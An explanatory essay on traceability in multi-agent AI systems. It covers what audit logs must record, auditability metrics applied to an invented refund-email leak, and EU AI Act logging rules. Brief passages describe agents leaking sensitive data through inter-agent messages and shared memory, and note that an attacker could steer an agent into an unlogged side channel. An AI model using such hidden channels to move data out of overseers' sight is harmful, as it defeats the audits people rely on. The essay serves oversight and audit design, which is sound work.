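# Traceability in multi-agent AI systems: what disclosure and audit logs must record, and how they can be checked

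## Components, messages, memory and logs

Traceability in a multi-agent AI system is the ability to follow an outcome back through the programs, messages and stored data that produced it. A multi-agent system divides one task among several AI programs, which pass work to each other, look up information and save notes for later. A component is any part of the system that receives, stores, transforms or sends information, such as an AI program, a database search, a memory store or a routing script. Traceability matters most to people who did not see the system run, such as an auditor or an engineer who has to explain its behavior later, because they have only the records.

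### Agents, tools and harnesses

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can call tools and send messages in pursuit of a task. A tool is an ordinary program, such as a database query or a mail sender, and a tool call is a piece of model output that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The model only turns text into more text, so a separate program, the harness, runs the agent and carries out its tool calls. *SkVM* (2026) describes the agent as having no direct contact with the outside world; the harness registers the tools, dispatches the calls and controls how much of the conversation goes into the context window, the text the model can take in at one time.

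*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) breaks the loop of one harness into phases. The harness first sets up the instructions and tools. It then assembles the conversation so far, sends it to the model, and routes the model's output to either a final answer or a tool. After a tool runs, the harness collects the result and checks the conversation's length. If the conversation exceeds a threshold, the harness compacts it before repeating the loop. The model then works from the shortened text, so a log with only the latest version of the conversation would no longer contain what the model received at an earlier step.

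The harness usually writes the log as well. An audit log is a time-ordered record of events that lets someone who wasn't there establish what happened. A transcript is the log of a single agent's run, including its inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A flight-booking agent's transcript may end with a confirmation of the booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database.

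Anthropic uses "trace" as another word for transcript, which works when there is only one agent. With several agents, the two terms need separate meanings. A trace is then the linked records of one task across all the components that worked on it, so even good transcripts do not make a trace unless something connects them.

### How one request becomes many messages

Larger systems add an orchestrator, a component that splits a task and assigns the parts to other agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one in commercial use. A lead agent receives the user's question, plans the research and saves the plan to a memory store, because the system truncates any context longer than 200,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) and the plan could be lost. The lead agent then creates subagents, typically three to five at once, each with its own context. They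 run web searches, evaluate the results and send back their findings. The lead agent either creates more subagents or passes everything to another agent, which adds citations before the answer goes to the user. Anthropic reports that such systems use about fifteen times as many tokens as a chat, a rough indication of how much text a full record would contain.

Most of that text never reaches the lead agent. In the harnesses that *RocketSmith* (2026) describes, a subagent works in its own context window and only a summary of its final response enters the parent's conversation. This is meant to keep the parent's context short, but it also means that the parent's transcript omits the searches and dead ends behind the subagent's conclusion. Anthropic ran into this problem when users reported that agents were failing to find obvious information. Its engineers could not tell whether the queries,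 the choice of sources or the tools were at fault until they added full tracing.

### What shared memory adds

A message at least has a sender and a moment. Memory is harder to follow, because one component can write something today that another component reads next week on behalf of somebody else. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, reduce a shared memory to a few operations. Let S be the content of the store when user u sends request x, and let y and a be the agent's answer and actions. A write operation W then updates the store:

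S′ = W(S, u, x, y, a)

Later another user, v, sends a request x₂. A read operation R selects some part z of whatever the store then holds, and the agent, which the model treats as a function f, works from that part:

z = R(S′, v, x₂), and (y₂, a₂) = f(v, x₂, z)

The second user's answer thus depends, through z, on a stranger's earlier request, although no message ever passed between the two of them.

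Yang and colleagues measured how easily memory shared between users can cause errors without an attacker. In one of their cases, a user tells the agent that "last year" means the past twelve months, and the agent later applies that definition to a colleague who meant the calendar year. They ran each later task with and without the earlier interaction in the store, using only tasks that succeeded without it. The earlier interaction changed the result in 57% to 71% of runs, depending on the data set. These figures are not rates for ordinary offices, because the researchers wrote the conventions by hand, paired them with related tasks, and tested one older model (GPT-4o). The study also tested the carryover of conventions, not personal data. The method is perhaps more useful to an investigator than the rates. Comparing runs with and without a stored entry can establish that the entry caused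 a result, but this requires the earlier contents of the store.

### A refund and a wrong address

In an invented example, an online shop handles refunds with an orchestrator, a records agent that reads customer records, an email agent that drafts messages, an email tool that sends them, and a memory that the agents share. On Monday a customer, Dana Reyes, asks for a refund on a broken lamp. The orchestrator sends the order number to the records agent, which queries the customer database and saves a note with her name, address and refund amount in the shared memory. The orchestrator instructs the email agent to confirm the refund. The email agent searches the memory for the details, drafts the email and calls the email tool. On Tuesday Reyes replies that the money has arrived, but that according to the email a courier will collect the lamp from an address in another town, where somebody else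 lives.

In this version, the memory search is at fault. The shop had refunded a man named Tom Hale for a lamp the Friday before, his note was still in the store, and the search returned it together with hers. The email agent took the address from the wrong note. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar failure in experiments with synthetic users, called MemLeak, in which a search over a pooled store returned another user's entries. Partitioning the store, filtering by owner, and checking who owned the returned entries each blocked that path on its own.

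Nobody at the shop knows any of this on Tuesday. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) start from much the same case, in which an agent reads customer records and sends an email that turns out to disclose too much. They ask what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. They judge that these questions cannot be answered with confidence for most deployed agent systems. This can happen even when every component logs something, as at the shop, where each component keeps its logs separately.

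| Component | What its own log holds | What the investigator still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Two assignments and two replies of "done" | What either agent read or wrote |
| Records agent | One database query and one write to memory | The record that the query returned |
| Shared memory | Times of writes and searches | The notes each search returned, and for which request |
| Email agent | One memory search and the finished draft | The notes it worked from, and whose they were |
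| Email tool | Recipient, time and delivery status | The body of the email and the task behind it |

On the first question, several explanations fit these logs equally well. The database may have returned the wrong record, the memory search may have returned Hale's note, or the model may have made up a plausible address that happened to be real. The fault may even lie in something nobody had thought of as a component. tianpan.co's *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), an engineering blog post, describes a 2023 ChatGPT fault in which a cancelled request left data in a pool of reusable database connections. The next request on that connection received the previous user's response, including billing addresses. The application code was correct, so a log of what it did would have shown no error. The shop also can't rely on times to match entries across its logs. If forty refunds went through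 in the same hour, it could only guess which memory search belonged to Reyes unless the logs shared an identifier for the task.

A stranger's address in the email doesn't by itself show that the system broke a rule. The customer may have sent a lamp to a friend as a present, in which case the email should contain the friend's address. The investigator has to know whose address it was and how it got there. Other rules can't be checked because the logs lack a field they depend on. Suppose the shop requires a member of staff to approve every email that contains a postal address, but none of its logs has a field for approvals. Nian and colleagues give such a check three possible results: comply, violate, or undecidable from the record. They prove that if a rule depends on a field and no relevant record has that field, the result is undecidable, however many events the log contains.

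Responsibility is the hardest of the three. Nian and colleagues describe a log that records a call by Agent B to an outside service but omits that Agent A had started the task. A reader can see which component made the call but can't trace it back to Agent A. At the shop, the email tool sent the address, the email agent supplied it, the orchestrator asked for the email, and an engineer had decided months earlier to keep all customers' notes in one store. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), separates what happened in a run from what influenced the outcome, and both from what evidence supports it. A false memory entry can cause an action without being evidence for anything. Hale's note influenced the email to Reyes but was no evidence of where her lamp was, and a log that only lists events in order records neither fact.

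The components may also belong to different companies. Srinivasan, writing on a Berkeley law journal's blog, considers a chain in which one company's agent hands a task to a second company's agent, which calls a third's. The person who ran the first agent may not know which others took part. She argues that without a record of the instructions and data at each handoff, an injured party can hardly show which agent caused the harm, and a court has no evidence for dividing the fault. She gives no count to support her claim that such handoffs mostly go unlogged, but the legal difficulty arises wherever they do.

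Reyes could complain only because the address reached her. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) report a scheduling agent that returned a clean appointment confirmation while its message to another agent carried the patient's complete medical record. They list seven channels that data can take through such a system, including tool arguments, logs and generated files, and measured three of them: final outputs, messages between agents, and shared memory. Sensitive data that the task did not need appeared in the final output in 27.2% of runs and in at least one of the three channels in 68.9%. An investigator who checked only final outputs would therefore miss about three in five of the runs that leaked. The paper gives the missed share of violations as 41.7%, but by its own figures that is a share of all runs. The test covered older models, including GPT-4o and Claude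 3.5 Sonnet, and only coordinator-and-worker arrangements. Any unnecessary field passed between components counted as a leak, whether or not an outsider saw it.

### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal: an auditor should be able to tell whether the system kept to its policy and, if it did not, who or what was responsible. A system has auditability if it produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to do this. Auditing is the activity of reconstructing the system's behaviour, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. The system must be auditable while it runs, because even an excellent auditor cannot later recover a field that every record omitted and that left no trace elsewhere. Signing a log also does not prove that nobody altered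 it before it was signed.

*Auditable Agents* centrally claims that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which nearly follows from the paper's definition of accountability. A legislature could instead make the shop liable for whatever its agents send, without requiring any trace. Srinivasan mentions a milder rule, under which the developer of the orchestrating agent is presumed to bear primary responsibility unless it can show otherwise. Reyes would then know whom to sue, but the pooled memory could still go undetected, and the developer would need trace records to rebut the presumption.

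Live monitoring is different from tracing. A monitor watches a running system for signs that somebody should step in, and a blocking tool stops a forbidden action before it takes effect. On Monday the shop's dashboard would have shown a delivered email and no errors. Even if a blocking tool had stopped the email, someone would still have had to find out why Hale's address was in the draft. A checkpoint that inspects each tool call for monitoring can also write a record for tracing, but the two uses require different information. For privacy reasons, Anthropic monitors its research system through patterns of agent decisions and interactions, without looking at the contents of individual conversations. This is a sensible way to find common failures, but it could not settle a complaint that depends on one line of one email.

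### Kinds of evidence

Sources on making such systems traceable differ in how much they can establish. A formal argument, like the proof about missing fields, holds for every system that fits its definitions, but it doesn't show how many systems do. Legal texts and standards set out what operators must record, which may differ a good deal from what they do record. Engineering designs show that a method of logging or checking can work and roughly what resources it takes, but the people who built the method usually made the measurements. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that all three blocks of evidence in their paper rest on their own tools.

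Controlled experiments give the best evidence about causes, because the experimenter knows what entered the system and can run it again without the suspect entry. However, their scenarios are artificial and their models soon become outdated. Surveys of deployed systems are closer to practice but cover only what vendors publish or researchers can inspect. The research literature also has weak areas. Of the 71 works that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 17 were preprints without peer review, concentrated in runtime enforcement, information-flow auditing and the recording of agent runs, and no benchmark in their catalogue tested the whole chain of provenance. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, outside investigators had to work from the records of a real event. The incident can show what they managed to reconstruct, but a single case shows very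 little about how often others would manage the same.

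## What full disclosure would have to contain

To explain the refund email, an investigator needs a record of every message that passed between components, everything a component kept for later, and whatever determined each component's choices. Full disclosure would cover all three in enough detail for someone who wasn't there to trace the wrong address from Tom Hale's note to Dana Reyes's inbox.

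### Messages between components

For each message, the record must include the sender, recipient, time, content, channel, the authority behind the message, and the earlier message it answers. The sender must be identified as a particular running agent, because an orchestrator may start several copies of the same subagent. The link to the earlier message is needed because, if the shop handles two refunds at once, a reply of "done" could refer to either.

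Some agent logs omit even the time of each action. Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tried to check rules on recorded runs from two benchmarks for attacks on agents. The runs had no timestamps, so the researchers could not evaluate rules with time limits. They had to write their own logs to test such rules, and in those logs identical actions received different verdicts depending only on the elapsed time.

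Content takes the most space. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, keep the full text in a separate store with restricted access and put only identifiers, labels and hashes in the log. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text, and it changes if the text does. The log records averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand of them take up about half a megabyte, not counting the stored text.

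Authority means whom a component acts for and what it is allowed to do. In the event format from *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), the record of a handoff between agents includes the requesting agent's identity, the hash of the matching event in that agent's own log, and the scope of the authority it passed on. At the shop, the scope would show whether the email agent had permission to read every customer's notes or only those about Reyes.

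### Retained information

Retained information is whatever a component keeps beyond one step and may use later: its context, memory files, caches and shared stores. The inventory must give each item's content and location, who wrote and read it, its version, and when it expires. For a write to memory, Shah and Kathrotia would also record which pieces of input the entry came from, the trust level the system assigned to their source, and the result of any check on them.

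Agent systems also rewrite the information they store, and can lose the conditions attached to it. Hale's note might have read "collect from this address, this order only". A program that merges old notes could shorten this to "collect lamps from this address". Shah and Kathrotia cite tests by Zhan and colleagues, who found this kind of loss in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. They also cite ConPACT, a test suite for context compaction, on which the compaction programs kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. The log therefore needs an entry for each merge and compaction, with the sources, the result and a pointer to the full earlier text.

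Versions matter because the store may have changed by the time an investigator wants to rerun a task with and without a suspect entry, as Yang and colleagues did. Expiry dates can conflict. If the shop deletes transcripts after 30 days but keeps notes for a year, an eleven-month-old note has no traceable origin. Shah and Kathrotia would keep the part of a transcript that fed a memory for as long as the memory exists.

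### Decision logic

Decision logic is what determines a component's choice. For an ordinary program, that is mostly code and settings. For an agent, it also includes its instructions, the model version, its permissions, the routing rules that sent it the task, and any human approval it had to obtain. The model's own computation is also part of the decision logic, although an agent's written reasoning may not reveal any of it. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out written reasoning. They argue that it varies between providers and versions, raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and that a provider's contract may forbid logging it.

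They instead record the context of the decision: the proposed action, the result of each automatic check and the policy version it applied, and hashes of the agent's code and tools. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sketches a similar log entry that links a tool call to its session, the agent's current plan and the permission token used. An investigator could then search for every call that used a certain permission after the plan had changed. The entry is an illustration, and the search would work only if a working system filled in all of those fields.

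Logs tend to record approvals only as text, with no separate field for them. Kekatos and colleagues counted approvals in 1,980 recorded runs of τ-bench, a benchmark whose rules require an agent to get the user's confirmation before it changes anything. None of the 26 tools was an approval tool, yet in 52.5% of runs the user had explicitly given permission in writing before the change. A person can usually tell what "yes, go ahead" refers to, but a program that checks rules needs a field. Bindschaedler and colleagues store who approved, when, and the exact prompt that the approver saw. At the shop, a member of staff might approve one draft and the agent might send another. Shah and Kathrotia add a count of how often the system has used each approval, because an agent that retries a failed action may use the same approval twice.

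### A document about the system and a log of events

Some of these items describe the system and change only when somebody redesigns it. They belong in a standing disclosure, which readers can study before anything goes wrong. Other items exist only once the system runs, so they belong in a log.

| Inventory | Standing disclosure | Run-time disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Components, channels, and who may address whom | Each message, with its sender, recipient, time, content, channel, authority and the message it answers |
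| Retained information | Stores, access rules and retention periods | Each write, read, merge and deletion, with the version |
| Decision logic | Code, routing rules, instructions, models, settings, and the actions that need approval | The versions in force at each step, the permissions used and the approvals given |

Neither the document nor the log can replace the other. The shop's document might explain that the email agent searches a shared memory, which would warn a careful reader about mix-ups, but it could not show which notes Monday's search returned. A log of that search would not show that the shop could have given each customer a separate memory. Comparing the two can also reveal problems, because if the log contains a message sent over a channel that the document omits, either the document is wrong or a component is doing something its designers did not intend.

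### Channels that nobody listed

An undeclared channel is a path that lets components exchange information but is not listed in the design as a means of communication. Two agents with access to the same folder have such a channel, even if no one intended it. One agent can save a file and the other can open it, and a complete log of their messages would not record the exchange. In the 2023 ChatGPT fault, the pool of database connections acted as an undeclared channel between users.

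The KV cache, where a model's server keeps intermediate results to avoid processing the same text twice, can have a similar effect. Zhang and Yang, whose experiments Shah and Kathrotia cite, let an agent abandon a line of work and removed the abandoned text from the next request. In 25 of 63 cases the leftover cache still changed a protected decision, and rebuilding the cache removed the effect in all 25. A complete log of those requests' text could not have explained the decisions. Shah and Kathrotia expect the fault mainly where a server keeps a session open across the interruption, and they propose that the log record which cache the server was using.

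A list of declared channels comes from the design, so it can only be as complete as the designers' knowledge of their system. A safer inventory lists which components can write to and which can read from every file, cache, account and network address, and treats any place that one component can write and another can read as a possible channel. This list will be long if the system's permissions are generous, which is a reason to cut them. It will still miss any resource that nobody knew the components shared. Shah and Kathrotia include unlogged side channels among the problems their own design leaves open, since an attacker could steer an agent into using one.

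### The five parts of an audit verdict

Nian and colleagues come at the question from the other end. They begin with the verdict that an auditor wants to reach and ask what a record must contain to support it. They write the verdict as

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action under audit, c the context in which it occurred, ν the finding that it complied with a stated rule or violated it, r the component or chain of components responsible, and σ the guarantee that nobody has altered the record. Each part has its own condition, or "dimension": action recoverability for s, lifecycle coverage for c, policy checkability for ν, responsibility attribution for r, and evidence integrity for σ.

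The measures compare a run with its record. A run is a series of steps s₁, s₂, …, each with a type, an input, an output, a time and a context. F̂(sᵢ) is the set of fields that an auditor can recover for step sᵢ by combining all log entries about it, so two partial entries may together supply every field.

Action recoverability has two measures. Let S_rel be the steps that matter to policy and S_cov those of them with at least one recovered field. Let F_obs(sᵢ) be the fields needed to reconstruct the outward effect of a step. Then

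ACR = |S_cov| / |S_rel|

RF = (1 / |S_cov|) · Σ |F_obs(sᵢ) ∩ F̂(sᵢ)| / |F_obs(sᵢ)|, summed over the steps in S_cov

The action coverage rate (ACR) is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Record fidelity (RF) is the average share of needed fields recorded across the logged actions. A log that records every tool call but never the arguments has perfect coverage and very low fidelity.

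To measure lifecycle coverage, the researchers divide a run into phases such as drafting, approval and retry. LPC is the share of phases that appear in the record, and the gap burden (GB) is the total length of the missing phases, in time or steps. LPC alone would not show whether a missing phase lasted one step or a thousand.

Let Π be the set of rules and π(L) the result of checking rule π against record L, with ⊥ for "undecidable". Let ρ(sᵢ) be the true chain of responsibility for a step, from the component that carried it out back to the person who set it off, and ρ̂(sᵢ) the part of that chain that an auditor can recover. Then

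SPDR = |{π in Π : π(L) ≠ ⊥}| / |Π|

AC = |{sᵢ in S_rel : |ρ̂(sᵢ)| = |ρ(sᵢ)|}| / |S_rel|

SPDR is the share of rules for which the record is enough to determine compliance, and AC is the share of relevant actions with a complete chain. The rules must be structural, so that a program can check them using the record's fields, as with "This tool needs prior approval." A rule such as "do not reveal anything that could identify the customer" is excluded because it can't be checked this way.

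Evidence integrity is a scale with four levels:

- Level 0: anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed.
- Level 1: the log is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- Level 2: a chain of hashes links the entries, and a change to one breaks the links after it.
- Level 3: a digital signature lets an outsider verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them.

A run is auditable if each of these measures passes a threshold the operator sets. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on where to set it. They also define measures of the delay before a violation can be detected, the average length of the recovered chain and the time needed to verify a log, but none of these affects whether a run counts as auditable.

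### How one missing field blocks a rule

The paper's one proposition is about missing fields. The paper counts a rule as decidable only if the auditor can recover every field the rule requires from the steps whose records could help to decide it, taken together. These can include steps of another kind, such as an approval that precedes an email. If a required field is missing from all of these steps, the rule does not meet this condition, and logging more events in the same format will not change that.

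Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this is not a deep result, and it depends mostly on what counts as "required". A log can sometimes show whether a run complied with a rule even if it lacks some of the fields the rule mentions. If the shop demands approval for emails that contain a postal address, an email without one complies whether or not anybody approved it. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) gives a finer-grained method for such cases. It marks each basic statement about a run as true, false or unknown, checks as much of the rule as the log allows, and outputs a residual rule containing the conditions it could not settle. Any later extension of the log satisfies the original rule exactly when it satisfies the residual one. For the email to Reyes, which contained an address, the residual rule is that a member of staff approved it. An investigator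 can follow this up by asking staff.

The converse of the proposition is not always true, because a required field may appear somewhere in the pool but be missing for the email in question, or it may be present but hold a false value.

### Scoring the refund log

Suppose the refund to Reyes involved twelve relevant actions, and the shop's logs recorded nine of them. Each recorded action needs five fields: the actor, the time, the input, the output, and the order number that links the action to her request.

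| Action | Missing from the record | Complete chain back to Reyes |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's two assignments | Nothing | Yes, both |
| Two replies of "done" | Nothing | Yes, both |
| Database query | The customer record it returned | Yes |
| Write to shared memory | Text of the note, order number | No |
| Memory search | Search words, notes returned, order number | No |
| Draft of the email | The notes it used | Yes |
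| Sending of the email | Text of the email, order number | No |
| Payment, staff approval, a failed first attempt to send | The whole action | No, none of the three |

Coverage is 9/12, or 0.75. The nine recorded actions need 45 fields and have 36, so fidelity is 0.80. (RF averages over actions, which gives the same result when every action needs the same number of fields.) Six of the twelve actions have a complete chain, so AC is 0.50. If the phases are lookup, payment, drafting, approval, failed attempt and final sending, three of the six appear in the record, and the gap burden is three steps. Staff can edit the ordinary database tables that hold the logs, so integrity is level 0.

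The fidelity score, RF, overstates how complete the log is because it ignores actions with no record. If the three missing actions also needed five fields each, a full record would have 60 fields, and the shop would hold 60% of them. An operator who published only RF could raise it by leaving out poorly recorded actions. Deleting the memory search, for example, would raise RF to 34/40, or 0.85, while lowering coverage to 8/12.

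The shop has five rules:

- The orchestrator must hear from the records agent before it assigns the email. The times in its own log decide this.
- Every database query must contain an order number, and the logged query shows whether it did.
- The draft must state the refund amount, and the log holds the finished draft.
- A member of staff must approve any email with a postal address. No record has a field for approvals.
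- The email agent may use only notes that belong to the customer it is writing to. No record shows which notes the search returned or whose they were.

Three of the five rules are decidable, so SPDR is 0.60. Only the last rule matters for the leaked address, and it is undecidable because the field listing the returned notes and their owners is missing.

Hale's address in the draft does not prove that the email agent broke the rule. The database query may have returned Hale's record by mistake, and the records agent may have saved his address in a note under Reyes's name. The search would then have returned only her note, and the email agent would have obeyed the rule while sending the same wrong address. Both versions of Monday leave identical logs, so no method of reading the logs can give the right verdict in both cases, whether or not one accepts the paper's definition of "required". Filling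 in the three order numbers, the search words and the text of the email would raise fidelity to 41/45, about 0.91, but the two versions would still look the same. Recording the list of returned notes with their owners, a single field in the memory's log, would distinguish them.

### Whether five is the right number

Nian and colleagues claim that an audit needs exactly these five dimensions. They argue that none is redundant, because each can fail while the others hold. They also argue that any proposed sixth either falls under one of the five, as timeliness falls under policy checkability, or constrains the design of an audit, as privacy does.

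However, the number of dimensions depends on how the researchers wrote the verdict. A verdict with four or six parts would give four or six dimensions. They acknowledge that they have no formal proof of completeness and that other kinds of agent, such as robots, may need more dimensions.

The paper seems to be missing a condition that the auditor can get access to the record. Its definition of auditability includes exposing the evidence, but none of its measures with a threshold checks for this. They all assume that the auditor already has the record, so a company could keep a flawless signed log, refuse to hand it over, and still pass every test.

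Data flow, the path of a piece of information from its source to an output, is perhaps a stronger candidate. The responsibility chain shows that the orchestrator asked for the email, but not that the address came from Hale's note. An investigator with full inputs and outputs can often match the text by eye, but not once an agent has paraphrased it or if two notes contain the same address. Nian and colleagues could answer that policy checkability already covers data flow, because a rule about sources would require the relevant field. But a shop without such a rule could score full marks on all five dimensions and still be unable to explain the leak.

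An experiment by Shah and Kathrotia gives some support for treating data flow separately. They put 240 multi-step runs through a test program, planted a fault in half of them, and tried to find the faulty step from the records. With all fields, they found it in 98.3% of the faulty runs. Without the fields that link each piece of output to its inputs, they found it in 48.3%, a larger drop than from removing any other group of fields they tried. With only a log of tool calls, they found it in 16.7%. The percentages would probably be lower elsewhere, because the record format was built to expose the six kinds of fault they planted and the runs did not come from live production systems.

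One could also argue for fewer than five, because the paper treats approval both as an action that a log must record and as a phase of the run, so action recoverability and lifecycle coverage overlap. Wang and colleagues sort the research on agent traces by six dimensions and define nine relations between recorded items, but their scheme is for classifying papers, so the different number doesn't contradict the five. The five are a good checklist, but the argument for exactly five doesn't hold up.

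### Cards for logs and cards for agents

To make the checklist usable, Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card, a short standing disclosure that a developer would publish with an agent system. The developer would use it to state which relevant actions the system records, which phases the record covers, which rules a program can check, what chain of responsibility is available, what protects the record from changes, and what happens when logs are missing or detached from the output.

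Aegis, a program that checks tool calls before they run, has a partial card filled in by its own developers. It records each call's name, arguments, output, time and policy decision, and it signs its records, which puts it at level 3. The card also lists two limits that a buyer with several agents would want to know in advance. Aegis captures the component that acted but only part of the chain behind it, and it has no means of recovery if the logs disappear.

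Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) described an earlier card for agents in *Visibility into AI Agents*, which sets out how outsiders could learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They considered three measures: identifiers that mark an agent's outputs or requests, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. An identifier can carry an agent card with facts about the underlying system, the particular agent, and the people and companies behind it. Suggested entries include past incidents, the agent's goal, its tools and permissions, whether a user or another agent created it, and how easily a human can oversee it.

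The two cards would have exposed different faults at the shop. An agent card for the email agent would have listed its access to a memory containing every customer's notes, and someone might have questioned that access before Monday. An Auditability Card would have shown that the memory did not record what its searches returned.

Chan and colleagues also suggested that tool providers keep logs, because the log of the company running the agent might not be enough and the provider sees the effects on its own service. Logs may have to be kept after an agent stops running, in case its effects appear late, and investigators may have to combine the logs of two agents if one continues the other's work. The researchers were particularly worried about agents that start other agents, because they knew of no method for determining when this had happened. They presented these measures as options to study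 and did not call for immediate adoption. They also warned that people harmed by an agent may understand what it did and still lack the power to stop it.

### From definitions to a real log

Formal analysis of this kind yields necessary conditions. An engineer can check them before deployment by listing the rules and the fields each rule needs, then looking for fields that no component records.

The analysis cannot establish that a real log meets the conditions. The coverage rate divides by the number of relevant actions that took place, which is known to be twelve in the refund example only because the example is invented. An auditor with only the logs sees nine actions, has no reason to suspect a tenth, and so calculates coverage as 9/9. To discover the missing actions, she would need a bank statement for the payment, the member of staff for the approval, and the mail server's log for the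 failed attempt. The attribution score has the same weakness, since it compares the recovered chain with a true chain that the auditor does not have.

A designer can get further by building the system around its log. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes an architecture in which subagents may only propose changes to a shared state, and a single meta-agent accepts or declines each proposal. Only the meta-agent writes to the log, and it never removes an entry. Each decision produces exactly one entry, which contains either the reason for a refusal or a proof that the new state satisfies the system's rules. One can therefore prove that the design produces a complete log. The guarantee covers only decisions about the shared state, so the log would not show two subagents exchanging notes through a temporary file. It also holds for a deployed system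 only if the running program matches the design.

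## What laws and standards require to be recorded

The law will require some operators to keep the records described above. The main European rules are in the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act is evidence that operators have a duty to keep logs, but not that they comply with it, and its logging duties start to apply only in December 2027.

### Logs under the AI Act

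The logging duties cover high-risk AI systems, which are either safety components of products covered by the EU laws in Annex I of the Act or systems used for one of the sensitive purposes in Annex III. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, an article by a developer who is building log-signing software, gives the examples of agents that score credit applications, filter résumés or triage emergency calls. Most duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system.

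The basic rule is in the European Commission's *Article 12*, part of its online edition of the Act. A high-risk system must be technically able to record events automatically over its whole lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification", an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its intended purpose;
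- helping the provider monitor the system after it has gone on the market;
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

Article 12 sets minimum fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a watch list. Logs for these systems must contain the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Even logs with these fields might not have been enough to settle the refund case, because Article 12 does not expressly require the record that the input matched. The shop's logs similarly lacked the notes that its memory search returned.

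Every other provider must decide for itself which events are relevant. Two companies could log different things about similar systems and both reasonably claim to comply. Article 12 also doesn't require logs to be sealed against tampering, so a log at the lowest of Nian and colleagues' four integrity levels could apparently satisfy the wording of the Act. The Help Net Security article argues that a log that someone could silently alter has no value as evidence, and recommends signing each entry. This goes too far, because an editable log gains some weight if it agrees with an outside record such as a bank statement.

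Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to explain how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. At the shop, if the log lists no results for a memory search, the instructions might explain whether the search found nothing or the log has no field for results.

Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep a system's automatically generated logs, and the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the same of deployers, in both cases "to the extent such logs are under their control". They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

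Six months is short compared with the time regulators have to act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It gives the AI Office five years from an infringement to impose a fine. The AI Office is the Commission body that directly supervises some systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group. A provider that deletes its logs in the seventh month may have done nothing wrong, unless the system's purpose called for a longer period, and investigators who start work in the third year would then have no logs to examine. The AI Office can order a company under its supervision to retain data and documents, but only those that still exist.

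### The new dates and the systems they leave out

Annex III systems originally had to comply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved that date to 2 December 2027. Systems that are high-risk because of the products they belong to must comply from 2 August 2028. The legislators said they postponed the dates mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready in time.

The Act also exempts many older systems from the high-risk rules. If a provider lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model under this exemption, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A credit-scoring agent launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without Article 12 logs. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

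For agents, though, it is hard to say when a design has changed. An operator may replace the model, edit the instructions or add a tool every few weeks, and an agent with memory may behave differently even if nobody edits anything. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says that one of the main compliance problems for agents is a related one, how to distinguish substantial modification from adaptation that the provider anticipated. It concludes that high-risk agent systems whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's essential requirements. This is persuasive because one purpose of the logs is to reveal substantial modifications, and a provider without a record of how its system changed can't tell whether it has made one.

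### Whether the Act covers messages between agents

Help Net Security noted in spring 2026 that the Act did not mention AI agents by name. The Omnibus has since added "Agentic AI" to a new Annex XIV, but only in a list of codes for the technologies a certification body is competent to assess. The Act's logging rules do not mention messages between agents or shared memory.

The Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk systems in May 2026, and the law firm Arthur Cox reads them as requiring providers to assess complex and agentic systems as a whole. On that reading, a company could not avoid the rules by dividing a credit decision among several agents that each look harmless. The messages between those agents would then be internal events of one high-risk system, and Article 12 would cover any that were relevant to the article's three purposes, although this is an inference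 that a provider could contest.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that providers begin with an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, because those actions determine which laws apply. This is sensible for finding the relevant laws but less useful for tracing, because the inventory covers only external actions. The shop's inventory, for example, would include sending emails but could easily omit a search of the shop's own memory.

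### If three companies supply the agents

Suppose the shop trades in the EU and buys its orchestrator, records agent and email agent from three different companies. Refunds are not among the purposes listed in Annex III of the AI Act, so the Act's logging rules would not apply to Monday's email.

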